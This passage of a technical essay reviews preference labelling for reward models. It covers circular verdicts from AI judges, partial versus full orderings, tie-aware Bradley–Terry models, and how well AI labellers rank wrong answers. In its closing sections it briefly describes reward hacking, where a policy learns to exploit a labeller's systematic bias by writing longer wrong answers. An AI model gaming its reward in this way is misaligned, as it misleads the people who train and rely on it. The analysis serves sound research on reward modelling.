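Sorting by final answer first reduces the risk of a circle, as long as the labeller's scores can't override that sorting, because a circle can then form only among correct responses. The number of possible groups of three rises from one with three correct responses to 84 with nine.

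In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI judges go in circles. They had two judges compare chatbots' responses to general instructions and averaged the verdicts over both orders of presentation. GPT-3.5-Turbo, from the same family as Li and colleagues' labeller, gave inconsistent verdicts in 21% to 23% of groups of three, close to the 25% that would go in circles if every verdict were a coin toss. GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent in only 4% of groups when the chatbots differed clearly in quality and 8% when they were all close. These tasks had no reference answers, so GPT-3.5-Turbo may well have been more consistent on mathematics, but its rate here is still worrying.

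A low rate of circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) can be misleading when each prompt has many responses. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested four judges on eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges compared the summaries for coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of groups of three formed circles, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one. In the worst case, 17 of a document's 56 groups were circles, more than coin tosses would produce on average.

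Newer judges still rank responses in circles. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found circles in 5.0% of prompts with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 8.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2, using only four responses per prompt. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

### Ways to get an order back

The simplest remedy is to score each response once, on its own. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that this always produces consistent comparisons, because each response has a single number and a ranking by number can't contain a cycle. But a judge may miss differences that it would notice side by side. Liu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with two kinds of reward, a single score for each response and each response's share of pairwise wins.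 The model's score on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard rose from 49.1 to 51.6 with pairwise rewards but fell to 48.4 with single scores. On the first turn of MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, single scores did better (7.93 against 7.58). I expect the disadvantage of single scores to be smaller in mathematics, where the judge can compare each response with a reference solution, but these experiments didn't test that.

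A developer who already has pairwise scores can average each response's scores over all its opponents. In the example above, A and F average 9.5 and B averages 8.5, which is the right result. Li and colleagues don't describe doing this.

Another option is to require a minimum gap, so that one response beats another only if it scores at least 3 points more. With single scores of 10, 8 and 6, the 10 beats the 6 but the 8 is unranked against both. This is a partial order but not a ranking with ties. Requiring a gap makes sense when a difference of a point or two means little, but it is less reliable with pairwise scores. It would break the circle between A, B and F, because two of those wins are by a single point, but a labeller can also produce a circle in which every win is by 3 points or more.

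Developers can also drop any pair whose winner changes when the responses swap places, but this can discard much of the data. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* kept a group of three summaries only if the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. Only 117 to 365 of the 800 groups survived, depending on the judge and the prompt layout, and at most 1.7% of the surviving groups were circles. All the summaries were unusually hard to separate because they were close paraphrases of about the same length.

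Dropping pairs can also leave gaps in the order. If A beats B and B beats F, but the verdict on A and F was unstable, the remaining pairs don't form a partial order until someone adds A above F. This matters little for training, since scores that fit the first two pairs also put A above F.

Letting the judge answer "equal" can be another way to remove doubtful pairs. In the same study of summaries, this option alone made verdicts depend more on the order of the summaries in six of eight settings. It worked better when the judge compared the summaries on one quality at a time, after writing an analysis of each. Adding both the analysis and the "equal" option to quality-by-quality judging cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%, but the judge then picked a consistent winner in only 9% to 29% of comparisons.

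Finally, a program can find and delete the verdicts that cause circles. Liu and colleagues did this and reached 52.9 on Arena-Hard, compared with 51.6 for the plain share of wins. The gain is modest, since scores typically varied by about a point between training runs. Gupta and Kumar found that repairing rankings in a similar way did not bring them closer to human rankings overall.

Liu and colleagues' method assumes that circles come mostly from random error, in which case the verdict that conflicts with the others is probably the mistake. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) is evidence against this assumption. It found that a single underlying ranking plus independent random errors could not explain models' inconsistent choices for any model or dataset tested. One of the datasets consisted of moral dilemmas, which are very different from marking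 arithmetic. But the circle between A, B and F is also not random, since the labeller applies a different standard to each pair and might well produce the same circle if asked again.

None of these remedies makes the labels correct. A labeller that always prefers the longer response never produces a cycle, even when the longer response is worse. Liu and colleagues saw a trade-off between consistency and accuracy when they tried different judging prompts with one judge. The judging prompt that produced the fewest cycles (on 2.3% of prompts, down from 6.7%) also had the lowest accuracy on the pairs it decided, at 76.8% compared with 85.7%.

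### Partial and full orderings compared

If some comparisons are unreliable, leaving them out might be better than forcing a full ranking. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *RESCUE* by training Llama-2-7b, a small language model from Meta, to prefer some responses over others. They trained it directly on the rankings, without a separate reward model.

Their main task was textual entailment, deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each question they collected five responses: three from Llama-2-7b, one from GPT-3.5-Turbo and one from a person. Each response contained a short explanation and a label. They then ordered the responses in several ways and averaged the accuracy over four training sets of 2,000 to 20,000 questions.

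| Ordering | Type | Average accuracy | Accuracy with 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human first, then correct models, then incorrect ones | Partial | 86.35% | 82.86% |
| Correct above incorrect | Partial | 86.34% | 81.97% |
| Human above models | Partial | 85.28% | 80.70% |
| By similarity to the human response | Full | 85.15% | 81.01% |
| By GPT-3.5-Turbo's ranking | Full | 85.14% | 82.20% |
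| None (trained on human responses only) | – | 84.57% | 77.45% |

The best partial orderings beat the full ones by 1.2 points on average, which isn't much compared with the irregularities in the results. With GPT-3.5-Turbo's full ranking, for instance, accuracy fell from 86.62% to 85.02% when the training set doubled from 5,000 to 10,000 questions, then rose to 86.71% with 20,000. With 2,000 questions, that ranking also did slightly better than just ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

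Wang and colleagues suggest that partial orderings work better because full ones are hard to agree on and therefore noisy. But the ordering that only put human responses above models' was also partial, and it did barely better than the full rankings. The two successful orderings both used the known labels to put correct responses above incorrect ones. Similarity to a human response doesn't guarantee this order. GPT-3.5-Turbo was instructed to put responses with correct labels first, but it had to determine which ones those were. So the advantage may come from knowing which answers are right and have little to do with leaving pairs unranked. A fairer test would fill in the missing comparisons in the ordering by correctness and change nothing else.

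Wang and colleagues' second task was answering questions from a set of retrieved documents, only one of which contained the answer. Training on 1,000 questions, with correct responses ranked above incorrect ones, raised average accuracy from 40.96% to 46.92% with five documents and from 38.84% to 41.42% with ten. However, when the document with the answer came first out of ten, accuracy fell from 46.41% to 35.72%. They compared this training only with the untrained model, so the experiment gives no evidence on whether a full ordering would have done worse.

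### Criteria in a fixed sequence

A more recent project avoids circles by design. In September 2026, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, described how they built preference pairs for questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Four language models answered 100 questions using six sets of retrieved passages for each, three with the passage needed to answer and three without it. This gave 2,400 responses. An AI labeller then assessed each response separately on up to four criteria:

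1. Does it attempt an answer or decline?
2. Do the passages support what it says?
3. Is it correct?
4. Is it complete?

To compare two responses, a program goes down the list of criteria and decides by the first one on which they differ, much as a dictionary orders words by the first letter that differs. If the passages don't contain the answer, only the first criterion counts, and a response that declines to answer ranks above one that answers. Because each response has one fixed set of labels, the result is always a ranking with ties.

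Unlike Li and colleagues' scheme, the sequence puts support from the passages ahead of correctness, which is a little like checking the steps before the answer. It can also rank two incorrect responses, for example if the passages support one better than the other.

Franzone and colleagues discard the ties, which leaves 1,220 of the 3,600 possible pairs. As with Li and colleagues' wrong answers, matching labels on every criterion suggest that two responses are equally good, but discarding the pair treats it as unjudged.

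Most of the surviving pairs provide little information about legal reasoning. The first criterion decided 957 of them (78%), while support from the passages decided 169, correctness 56 and completeness 38. Refusals were much shorter than answers, at about 11 tokens (words or pieces of words) versus roughly 100. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the original pairs raised its accuracy at picking the preferred response only from 59.3% to 61.9%. After Franzone and colleagues rewrote responses to even out their lengths, training raised it to 81.8%. They don't test discarding ties separately, so the result is evidence for balancing lengths, not for leaving pairs unranked.

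They also had three other models label the same responses to check whether the pairs depended on the choice of labeller. Overall, 91.7% of the pairs kept the same winner and only 1.2% reversed, with most of the rest presumably becoming ties. Agreement varied widely across the criteria. Pairs decided by whether the response attempted an answer kept their winner 99.8% of the time, which implies that only about 62% of the other 263 pairs did.

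## What a reward model learns about pairs it is never shown

Leaving C and D unranked removes one comparison from the training data, but the reward model still scores both responses. Unless the scores are equal, one response scores higher, and the policy learns from that difference. Which one scores higher depends on all the other comparisons.

### The loss for one prompt

Li and colleagues found that their reward model overfitted easily when they shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, so they kept each prompt's pairs in the same batch. The model scores each response once, and the program uses those scores to calculate the loss for every labelled pair. Five responses form ten pairs, so the model runs five times instead of 20.

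They also clip every score to the range from −10 to 10. If $s_i$ is the clipped score of response $i$ and $k$ is the number of responses, the loss for one prompt is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{k(k-1)/2}\sum_{(w,\,l)} \log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

where the sum covers only the labelled pairs. For the four haircut responses, with $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ for their scores, this is

$$-\tfrac{1}{6}\big[\log\sigma(a-b)+\log\sigma(a-c)+\log\sigma(a-d)+\log\sigma(b-c)+\log\sigma(b-d)\big]$$

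No term contains $c-d$. But $c$ and $d$ each appear twice, in the comparisons with A and B, so training still moves both scores.

The formula divides by six although only five pairs contribute, and the mismatch is larger on hard problems. In a batch of five responses with one correct answer, only four of the ten pairs have a winner. Dividing the sum of the four losses by ten gives that prompt 40% of the weight of a prompt where all ten pairs have a winner, so hard problems count for less in training. Dividing by four instead makes the two prompts count equally and gives each pair from the hard problem 2.5 times its previous weight.

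Li and colleagues don't make clear which they did. Their formula divides by the number of possible pairs, but it also has an expectation sign, which normally means an average has already been taken. Read literally, it averages over the labelled pairs and then divides by ten again, which shrinks every prompt's loss by the same factor, so the prompts still count equally. They borrowed the formula from earlier work by OpenAI and don't say whether they adapted it to missing pairs. Either way, the division only changes how much one prompt counts relative to another, and all the labelled pairs within a prompt have the same weight.

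### How the scores of two wrong answers move

Setting the division aside, each correct response $w$ pushes a wrong response $i$ down by $\sigma(s_i - s_w)$. The total push on a wrong response is

$$\sum_{w \in R_c} \sigma(s_i - s_w)$$

Suppose A is the only correct response and the scores are 1 for A, 0.5 for C and −0.5 for D. The downward push is $\sigma(-0.5)$, or 0.38, on C and $\sigma(-1.5)$, or 0.18, on D. C falls about twice as fast because its score is closer to A's, so the gap between C and D narrows even though nobody has labelled them a tie.

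This narrowing is slow and incomplete. If the three scores could move independently in small steps, the gap between C and D would fall from 1 to just under 0.3 by the time A led C by 5 points. The push on C would then be less than 0.01, and very little would change after that.

In sport, results against a common opponent can show which of two players is better even if they have never met. If A beat C in 90% of their games and D in 99%, A's odds would be 9 to 1 against C and 99 to 1 against D, and the Bradley–Terry model would make C an 11-to-1 favorite over D. Hybrid labels contain no such information, because A beats both C and D every time.

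A competitor that always loses also has no finite best score under the Bradley–Terry model, since a lower score always fits the results better. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) describes ranking software with a built-in penalty that keeps such estimates finite. Clipping has a similar effect here. If the scores can move freely, the haircut loss is lowest with A at 10, B at about 0.35, and C and D exactly tied at −10. But a real training run would stop long before reaching those scores, because the pushes become tiny.

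### What other pairs teach the model

A real reward model computes all its scores with one neural network, so any adjustment that raises A's score also changes the scores of responses that resemble A.

As an extreme example, suppose a reward model scores an answer by multiplying its number of steps by a single adjustable weight. A, B and C have two steps each and D has one. The pairs that rank A and B above D increase the weight. The pairs that rank A above B, and both above C, don't change it because all three have the same number of steps. C therefore rises above D and the gap between them grows, the opposite of what happened with independent scores. A teacher would agree with that order, but the model would also rank a muddled ten-step answer above C.

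A large network can use far more than a count of steps. It might learn from correct responses to recognise a sound first step, which would be a good reason to rank C above D. It might equally learn from the open questions, where Li and colleagues kept the basic labels, to prefer detail. If the pair is omitted, its order depends on what the network has learned elsewhere.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss fits the preferences for each pair with a weight proportional to how often the pair appears in the data. A pair that never appears has no weight. With unlimited data, training recovers the preferences for the pairs that were compared, provided some set of scores can represent them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, likewise describes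 the learned reward as "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data".

Predictions for other pairs depend on the margin and on what Pukdee and colleagues call connectivity. The margin is how far apart the true scores are. Connectivity is how well the training comparisons determine the differences between the responses that matter at test time. They checked whether predictions depend on both by training small reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and testing all of them on pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback.

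| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The first two datasets focus on safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. Models trained on them did worse than the one trained on SHP, despite larger margins. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule. An existing reward model also supplied the test labels, so "accuracy" means agreement with that model. In simulations, low connectivity was reliably accompanied by poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

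With hybrid labelling, the reward model is never trained on comparisons between two wrong answers to the same problem. This is a concern because the policy may write many wrong answers during its own training.

### Strong preferences where none were taught

A translation experiment shows how large the resulting differences can be. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preference pairs but no separate reward model. The trained policy still implies a score for each response, based on how much more likely the response has become since training began.

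Researchers had a language model translate a set of Chinese sentences into English, 32 times each, and scored the translations with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations of a sentence formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. The researchers then trained a policy on the clear pairs alone and examined the scores it implied for new sentences.

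On clear pairs, the better translation led by 8.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 12.0. On tied pairs, the average lead was only 0.7, but the standard deviation was 13.2. The policy did not consistently score the slightly better translation higher, but it usually scored one far above the other, so the implied probability that one would win was nearly always close to 0 or 1.

So leaving tied pairs out of the training data did not make the policy indifferent between them. A reward model could likewise score C and D differently, though the size of the effect may differ. DPO's implied scores come from the probabilities of whole texts, which can vary a lot for reasons unrelated to quality. Training on only the best and worst of 32 translations may also have made the policy's preferences more extreme.

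These differences matter once reinforcement learning begins. If C scores 0.5 more than D and the drift penalty has a weight of 0.1, as in the earlier example of overrated steps, the best policy makes the ratio of C's probability to D's about 148 times what it was before training. Actual training stops well short of that limit but moves toward it.

### Prompts with no correct response

If all the responses to a prompt are wrong, the loss for that prompt has no terms, so its gradient is zero. The reward model can't learn from that prompt that the responses are bad, since the loss only compares scores within a prompt.

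Li and colleagues nevertheless trained the policy on their entire prompt collection, including any problem that none of the nine collected responses solved. The reward model learned nothing from such a problem. If the policy can't solve it either, the policy will be rewarded entirely for differences between wrong answers.

Adding a worked solution to the nine wrong responses would give the reward model nine usable pairs, each comparing a wrong response with a better one. The wrong responses would still not be ranked against each other. Li and colleagues don't mention trying this.

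### Training on an explicit tie

To teach a reward model that two responses are equally good, a developer needs a loss that is lowest when their scores are equal. Two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model provide such a loss by assigning a probability to a tie. Here $d$ is the score gap $s_i - s_j$.

The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that a judge can't perceive small differences and declares a tie when the difference falls below a threshold. Its parameter $\nu$ is at least 1, and higher values make ties more common:

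$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+\nu e^{-d}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu^2-1}{(1+\nu e^{-d})(1+\nu e^{d})}$$

The Davidson model, from 1970, starts from a different requirement. If a comparison does not end in a tie, the chance that $i$ wins should be the same as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. With $\delta$ controlling how common ties are,

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+\delta}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\delta}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+\delta}$$

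When $\nu$ is 2 and $\delta$ is 1, both models give two equally strong responses a one-in-three chance of a tie. The table shows how that chance falls as the gap between their scores grows, and how strongly a tie label pulls on each score.

| Gap | Tie probability, Rao–Kupper | Tie probability, Davidson | Pull, Rao–Kupper | Pull, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.307 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
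| 2 | 0.150 | 0.245 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.066 | 0.175 | 0.89 | 0.37 |

With C at 0.5 and D at −0.5 again, a Rao–Kupper tie label pushes C down and D up at a rate of 0.42 each, so the gap closes at a rate of 0.84. Without a tie label, the comparisons with A closed it at a rate of 0.20. The tie label's effect also depends only on the gap between C and D, so it doesn't weaken as A moves further ahead.

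A developer can also keep the ordinary loss and count a tie as half a win for each side, which *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (Wainer, 2022) describes as common. When two scores differ by 1, this method pulls them together with a force of 0.23, which falls between the forces for the two models in the table. The Davidson model is closely related. Firth and colleagues explain that if every competitor meets every other equally often, the Davidson model gives the same ranking as awarding two points for a win and one for a tie, whatever the value of $\delta$.

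One tie parameter may not be enough for varied data. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) fitted both models to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The errors on ties exceeded 10%, but letting the tie parameter vary between pairs of chatbots reduced them about a hundredfold. A reward model that covers both arithmetic and poetry may have a similar problem, since two correct sums are probably more likely to tie than two decent poems.

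Unlike omitting a pair, labelling it a tie also asserts that the two answers are equally good, which may be false. Wainer warns researchers who compare algorithms not to treat "no significant difference" as proof of equivalence, because the test may have had too little data. Similarly, a labeller's inability to decide between C and D doesn't show that they are equally good. If C is better, a tie label would train the reward model to ignore whatever it had correctly learned about sound first steps. Omitting pairs the labeller can't judge is more honest, though it leaves the scores uncontrolled.

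### Forced winners and dropped ties

Many datasets contain no ties because the labellers had to pick a winner. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what this does to the scores. They assume that people's real preferences follow the Rao–Kupper model and that a labeller who sees a tie picks a winner at random. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model trained on unlimited labels of this kind learns the gap

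$$\hat d = d + \log\frac{2\nu+(1+\nu^2)e^{-d}}{1+\nu^2+2\nu e^{-d}}$$

The added term always has the opposite sign to $d$, so the learned gap is too small. A true gap of 1 becomes 0.90 when $\nu = 2$ and 0.58 when $\nu = 5$, where ties are much more common. The order of the responses stays the same, and the shrinkage never exceeds $\log\frac{1+\nu^2}{2\nu}$, which is 0.22 for $\nu = 2$ and 0.96 for $\nu = 5$.

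Dropping the ties has a different effect, because the reward model then learns only from comparisons with a winner. By the same formulas, these comparisons exaggerate the gap between the two answers under the Rao–Kupper model but not under the Davidson model, where the odds when there is a winner are the same as in a model without ties. The table gives the gap a reward model would learn when the true gap is 1, again with $\nu$ at 2 and $\delta$ at 1.

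| What happens to the ties | If Rao–Kupper is true | If Davidson is true |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers pick a winner at random | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Developers drop them | 1.31 | 1.00 |

These calculations apply to similar pairs that sometimes tie and sometimes have a winner. In hybrid labelling, these are pairs of correct responses, which tie under Li and colleagues' formula when the labeller gives both the same score. Pairs of wrong answers never have a winner, so there is no learned gap that dropping ties could exaggerate.

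The assumption of random choice fits a tired person better than an AI labeller that consistently favours longer or more detailed answers. Shrunken gaps would be a minor problem compared with that bias.

### Does training with ties help?

Chen and colleagues compared four ways of training on their translation pairs. They set the parameters of both tie models so that equally good translations would tie half the time. The table gives the average lead of the better translation on new sentences, with the standard deviation.

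| Training data and loss | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only, ordinary DPO | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| Both kinds, ordinary DPO with a winner for each tie | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Both kinds, Rao–Kupper | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Both kinds, Davidson | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

Tie labels brought the scores of tied translations close together while keeping those of clear pairs apart, and made it easier to tell the two kinds of pair apart by score. With a Rao–Kupper rule for classifying pairs, the policy trained only on clear pairs recognised 87.1% of clear pairs but 33.1% of ties. After training with Rao–Kupper ties, it recognised 74.5% of clear pairs and 71.7% of ties.

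Chen and colleagues tested adding tied pairs to the training data for Chinese and French translation and for summarising posts. When they used ordinary DPO and treated the slightly better response in each tied pair as the winner, results got worse at nearly every level of drift from the starting model. When they labelled the same pairs as ties, performance returned to about the level reached with clear pairs alone, but with less drift. For a developer who already discards ties, the benefit of labelling them instead would be a policy that stays closer to its starting point.

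Liu, Ge and Zhu report larger benefits, but their evidence is weaker. They first simulated preferences with known scores and ties, and found that a tie-aware reward model estimated the gaps between scores more accurately than an ordinary one. Its average error was 0.02 to 0.04 points lower, and the difference grew as ties became more common.

They then tried to correct for forced winners in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences without ties, by subtracting the estimated shrinkage during DPO training. With a very small model, accuracy at predicting human choices rose from 53.3% to 60.4% at the best setting. A larger model trained with the correction beat ordinary DPO in 55.8% of decided comparisons according to one AI judge and 53.7% according to another.

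Finally, Liu, Ge and Zhu used two open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, to identify ties in the same dataset of more than 160,000 pairs. Llama labelled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen labelled 3,553. These were too few to affect training on the full data, so they built smaller training sets with a higher share of ties. The advantage of the tie-aware loss grew with that share and was largest when every pair was a tie. The all-tie case is an easy test for the tie-aware loss, because ordinary DPO then trains only on pairs whose winner the labelling model rated no better than the loser. The result was weaker when Qwen labelled the ties and Llama judged the responses than with the roles reversed.

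Chen and colleagues labeled pairs as ties when their automatic scores differed only slightly, while Liu, Ge and Zhu used language models to label ties. Neither project used human labels for the ties or tested mathematical solutions, where a final answer can separate the clear pairs from the rest.

### Testing scores for equally good answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a direct test of how reward models treat equally good responses. The test, one of six parts of the benchmark, has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one without strongly preferring one correct answer to another.

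The score for this part checks whether all the correct answers are above all the incorrect ones, and whether the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread within the correct group. Suppose a reward model gives two equally sound haircut responses 3 and 1, and gives the incorrect response, C, 0.5. It passes the first check but fails the second, because the correct responses are 2 points apart and the lower one is only 0.5 above C. A policy trained on these scores would gain more from switching from the lower-scored sound response to the higher one than from replacing C with the lower one.

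The 21 top models in the published results scored between 67.2 and 90.6 on the part that tests ties. The best model overall, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork, scored 81.2, so it was not the best at handling ties. These results are from 2025, and newer models may do better.

It is less clear how much the score matters in use. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses on a range of tasks. Overall benchmark scores correlated with the results at 0.87, but scores for ties correlated less strongly. The researchers point out that none of those tasks required the skill. Choosing a single response is also a lenient test, because always picking red over green does no harm. In reinforcement learning, the same preference could gradually remove green from the policy's answers.

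*Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a later paper that evaluates AI judges, left out this part of the benchmark because it did not fit a set-up with one preferred response per prompt. The test also covers only answers that are equally right. A reward model could get full marks no matter how its scores for wrong answers varied, provided they all stayed far enough below its scores for correct ones.

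## The case for leaving wrong answers unranked

Li and colleagues give one reason for leaving C and D unranked, which is that a labeller would find it hard to put wrong answers in a sensible order. That reason supports their choice only if two other claims also hold, so the full argument has three premises:

1. AI labellers cannot rank wrong answers reliably.
2. Unreliable labels damage the reward model.
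3. Leaving the pairs out costs little.

Li and colleagues offer no experiment on any of the three, but later work bears on all of them.

### How well models rank wrong answers

Seven months after Li and colleagues published their scheme, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, tested the first premise directly. They needed tasks where a program could measure how wrong an answer is, and their main results come from four:

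- finding the shortest path through a network, where a slightly too long path is less wrong than a very long one
- filling three blanks with names that fit a set of facts, measured by the number of blanks filled correctly
- writing a biography, measured by the share of statements that Wikipedia passages support
- answering multiple-choice questions about common sense, where another model rates how plausible each option is

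A measure like the first would rank C above D in the haircut problem, because $28.25 is closer to the right total than $40. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that such measures are imperfect and may not reflect the reasoning, since an answer can be close by luck.

Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each wrote ten answers to every question. The researchers discarded the correct answers and had the same three models judge the wrong ones. The judging methods included comparing two answers directly and scoring answers from 0 to 5. Scoring let the researchers keep only the pairs with the largest score gaps. The full study covers seven models and eight datasets, and the table shows these three judges on the four main tasks.

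| Method | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 49.6% | 49.4% | 56.2% |
| Direct comparison, same winner in both orders | 53.3% | 53.6% | 62.4% |
| Scores, half of pairs with the largest gaps | 54.6% | 54.7% | 64.1% |
| Scores, tenth of pairs with the largest gaps | 55.8% | 59.0% | 70.9% |

The average over all methods was 55.3%, compared with 50% for chance. Li and colleagues' doubt was justified for their own labeller, since GPT-3.5, a model from the same family, did no better than chance at direct comparison.

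Even the 70.9% covers only a tenth of the pairs. In many of the others, the judge gave both answers the same score although one was more wrong.

GPT-4o also did much worse on its own answers. Averaged equally over the four tasks, its best method was right on 71% of pairs from the other two models but only 52% of its own. Part of this drop may be noise, because the results for GPT-4o's answers on the task with three blanks are all multiples of 20%, which suggests that only about five pairs were left after filtering. Without that task, the drop is smaller but still clear, from 67% to 56%. This matters for developers who use one model both to write responses and to label them.

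### Newer graders

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on a task also tended to be better at ranking wrong answers to it, so newer labellers should improve on these results. In recent tests, graders mostly give marks rather than compare two wrong answers, but the results show which marks they get wrong.

In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Google researchers had models classify olympiad proofs as correct, almost correct, partially correct or incorrect. Without a reference solution, the best model, o3, chose the right class for 54.0% of proofs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 44.3%. The researchers also built a grader that could see reference solutions and marking guidelines. On 840 solutions, it most often confused "partial" with "incorrect", a distinction close to the one between C and D.

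Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, found a similar pattern when Gemini 2.5 Pro marked olympiad solutions from 0 to 7 in a single pass. It separated complete solutions from incomplete ones well, but almost never gave a mark below 3, even to solutions that had made no progress. They then had the model pick the known solution most similar to the one it was marking, break that solution into its main steps, and divide the seven points among those steps before awarding any. On one set of solutions, this raised agreement with human marks from 0.36 to as much as 0.73. The two experts in the study by Ospanov and colleagues reached 0.76 on the same measure. A simple cut-off could then separate solutions with little or no progress from the rest.

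Adding a similar solution without the points scheme raised agreement to only 0.42. Hybrid labelling gives its labeller even less information, with a reference answer but no worked solution.

Ospanov and colleagues' test is close to a test on wrong answers, because they planted errors in known solutions to lower them to chosen marks. No model's agreement exceeded 0.53 without a solution or marking scheme, and all stayed below 0.70 even with both. In one of their methods, a model argued for each of the eight possible marks and then judged which argument was fairest. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from about 0.45 to 0.63.

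AI graders do better on university coursework. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) compared them with two human experts on 65 answers. The best AI graders agreed with the experts' reconciled marks about as well as the experts had agreed with each other. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on the quality of 86.67% of solutions, while the graduate assistants and a language model agreed on 67.33%. The model often found the mistake but treated it as more serious than the assistants did.

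How heavily a grader penalizes a mistake depends partly on its instructions. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) tested six current model configurations on grading a discrete mathematics exam. Telling them to be generous with partial credit reduced the average error per question for every model family.

Inaccurate marks don't always produce a poor ranking, since a grader that gives every solution two points too many still puts them in the right order. The first premise was true of gpt-3.5-turbo but is now too strong as a general claim. A current labeller with a worked solution and a points scheme can probably tell a nearly correct solution from a hopeless one, but it will be much less reliable at ranking two partly correct solutions to a hard problem.

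### Random errors and steady preferences

The second premise depends on what kind of errors the labeller makes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checking, calls an error random if it doesn't depend on the question or the response once the true verdict is known. An error is systematic if certain features of a response, such as a particular word or layout, cause it. During training, a policy can learn to produce those features and exploit the error, whereas a random error gives it no pattern to learn.

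Random errors shrink the gaps that a reward model learns. Suppose a labeller picks the less wrong of two answers with probability $p$, and let $d$ be the score gap in that answer's favour. The average Bradley–Terry loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(d) = p$, or

$$d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At 55.3% accuracy, the gap is about 0.21 in the right direction, and at 70.9% it is about 0.89. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a different form of the same formula, in which halving every gap turns a pair labelled correctly 90% of the time into one labelled correctly 75% of the time.

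A reward model can still learn something true from weak labels if there are enough of them. The majority is two standard errors from an even split after about 350 labels on similar pairs if the labels are 55.3% accurate, or about 19 if they are 70.9% accurate. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. Results still improved with more comparisons along the same kind of curve, although the researchers suspect that noisy labels need more comparisons before the curve shows clearly.

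Ambiguous pairs can harm a reward model when data is limited. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) made between 10% and 80% of its simulated comparisons close to coin tosses. The reward model got worse as that share rose, and the paper suggests filtering such pairs out. But the ambiguous pairs replaced clear ones, so some of the damage came from having fewer clear pairs. Hybrid labelling differs because ranking C against D would leave the other five haircut labels in place.

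Systematic errors don't average out. If a labeller always picks the longer of two wrong answers, and the longer one is less wrong in 70% of pairs, the labeller's accuracy is almost the same as GPT-4o's best result. But a reward model can fit every label by scoring length alone. Because the labels always favour the longer answer, the gap between the two scores can grow past 0.89. The policy can then raise its reward by writing longer wrong answers.

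Li and colleagues' results suggest that many of their labeller's errors were of this kind, since a reward model predicted the labeller's basic labels far more often than people agreed with them. If the errors had been random, even a reward model that always picked the better response would have matched the labels only about as often as people did.

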